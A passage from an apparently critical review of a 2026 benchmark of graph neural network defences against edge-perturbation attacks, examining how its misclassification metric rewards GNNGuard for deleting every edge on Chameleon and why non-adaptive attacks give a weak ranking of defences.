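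Ngo and colleagues suggest that the naive attack works because it prefers well-connected nodes, and because defences are prepared for the kind of changes that optimised attacks make. The first reason fits the difference between GRAND and the GCN. Attacks computed on a GCN avoid well-connected neighbours because a GCN gives them little weight. GRAND spreads features over up to eight steps, and a link to a hub brings a large part of the graph within that distance. Whatever the reason, the low success of six optimised attacks was a poor guide to how easily GRAND could be fooled.

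The ranking of attacks also differs between graphs. Nettack is the strongest attack overall on the three citation networks, but on Squirrel it changed only 1.9% of a GCN's predictions with one edge, while PR-BCD changed 69.9%. Testing with Nettack alone would have made an undefended GCN look almost perfectly robust on Squirrel.

### Zero errors on Chameleon

On Chameleon, GNNGuard misclassified 0.00% of the targets under every attack and every budget. Ngo and colleagues found that it had deleted all the edges. Linked pages in this network are often dissimilar, so GNNGuard's filter removed their links along with any the attacker added. This left what was in effect an MLP. Poisoning makes no difference either, because the model trains on the same edgeless graph whatever the attacker does.

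The zero is correct under the benchmark's counting rule. An attack succeeds if the model misclassifies a node that it classified correctly before the attack. (The printed pseudocode does the reverse and counts the nodes that stay correct.) The benchmark never targets nodes that the model already misclassifies, so it doesn't penalise a defence for losing correct predictions by deleting edges.

This way of counting makes sense for comparing several attacks on the same model, which is the main purpose of the benchmark, because it separates their damage from the model's ordinary mistakes. It becomes misleading when we compare defences. If the targets were a random sample of the correctly classified nodes, a model with clean accuracy $a$ and misclassification rate $m$ would keep an accuracy of about

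$$a\,(1-m)$$

under attack. Take Kipf and Welling's results on Cora, where a GCN got 81.5% and an MLP 55.1%. If an attack changed 29.6% of the GCN's correct predictions, as Nettack did with one edge, the GCN would still have 57.4%. It would be slightly more accurate than the MLP, yet the benchmark would give it 29.6 and the MLP a perfect 0. The MLP would be the better choice only if the attack changed more than 32% of the GCN's correct predictions.

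Reporting clean accuracy beside each misclassification rate would reveal the problem, and comparing each defence with an MLP trained on the same split would show how much it still gains from the graph. It would also help to report the share of genuine edges that each filter keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues measure accuracy relative to an MLP, so a defence that deletes every edge scores 0 in their experiments rather than the best possible result. Cinà and colleagues note that, for image classifiers, the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength depends on accuracy before the attack, so it doesn't fairly compare models that start from different levels.

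The missing information also makes other results on these graphs hard to interpret. With one edge changed at test time, RUNG misclassified only 1.7% of its targets on Squirrel and 1.3% on Chameleon, compared with about 18.6% on the citation networks. In the main text, Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence on such graphs. In the appendix, however, they treat the same drop from 18.6% to about 1.5% as a decline in performance and list RUNG among the defences that become unstable. They also mark the highest rates of successful attack as the best performance in a summary table. The low rates could mean that RUNG resists false links well, or that it ignores most links because linked pages differ so much. RUNG still misclassified 12% to 14% after poisoning attacks, so it hasn't discarded the graph completely, but we would need its accuracy to know whether it uses the graph well.

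GNNGuard's good results on the citation networks have a better basis. Its misclassification rate there rises with the budget, so some edges must still influence it. How much accuracy it gives up for this robustness is a separate question. Its misclassification rate of 31.4% on Squirrel, another network with many dissimilar neighbours, suggests that GNNGuard's behaviour can change completely depending on whether a graph's similarities fall just above or below its threshold.

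### Attackers who don't know the defence

Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks designed to get around a particular defence because they assume that in practice neither side knows the other's model. This assumption fits many attackers. A fraudster who creates fake accounts usually can't see a platform's model or compute its gradients, so results against a fully informed attacker could overstate the danger.

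But an attacker who knows very little about a defence can still guess that it compares neighbours, because GNNGuard's code is public and the idea is among the first a defender would have. Chen and colleagues' attacker made only this guess and still pushed the best homophily defence below an MLP. In GRB, Zheng and colleagues also assume that neither side knows the other's methods, but add that no defence can stay completely secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century cryptography rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. By that standard, a defence should keep at least part of its robustness when the attacker knows something about it.

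The 2026 ranking therefore supports only the claim that, among these nine defences, GNNGuard best resists edge changes chosen without accounting for a filter. It does not predict the order under adaptive attacks. RUNG was far more robust than GNNGuard when Hou and colleagues attacked each model directly, the reverse of their order here. GNNGuard also did worse than a tuned GCN in Mujkanovic and colleagues' evasion tests.

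Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, both on a GCN surrogate and directly on the defended model, and they describe the differences as marginal. This is at most weak evidence that knowledge of the defence hardly matters. By their count, the comparison used 1,500 of the 98,960 runs with attacks, and its results have too few rows to cover more than four of the nine defences.

A marginal difference can also mean that the adaptive attack failed to exploit information about the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, had to repair GNNGuard's gradients as part of their attack on it. If the adaptive PR-BCD does no more damage than the version computed on a GCN, its search is worth checking before crediting the defence.

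A benchmark could include stronger tests in which the attacker knows what kinds of defence exist but not which one is in use. It could run every model on the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published, which include attacks on seven defences. An injection benchmark could do the same with attacks that make false nodes resemble their neighbours.
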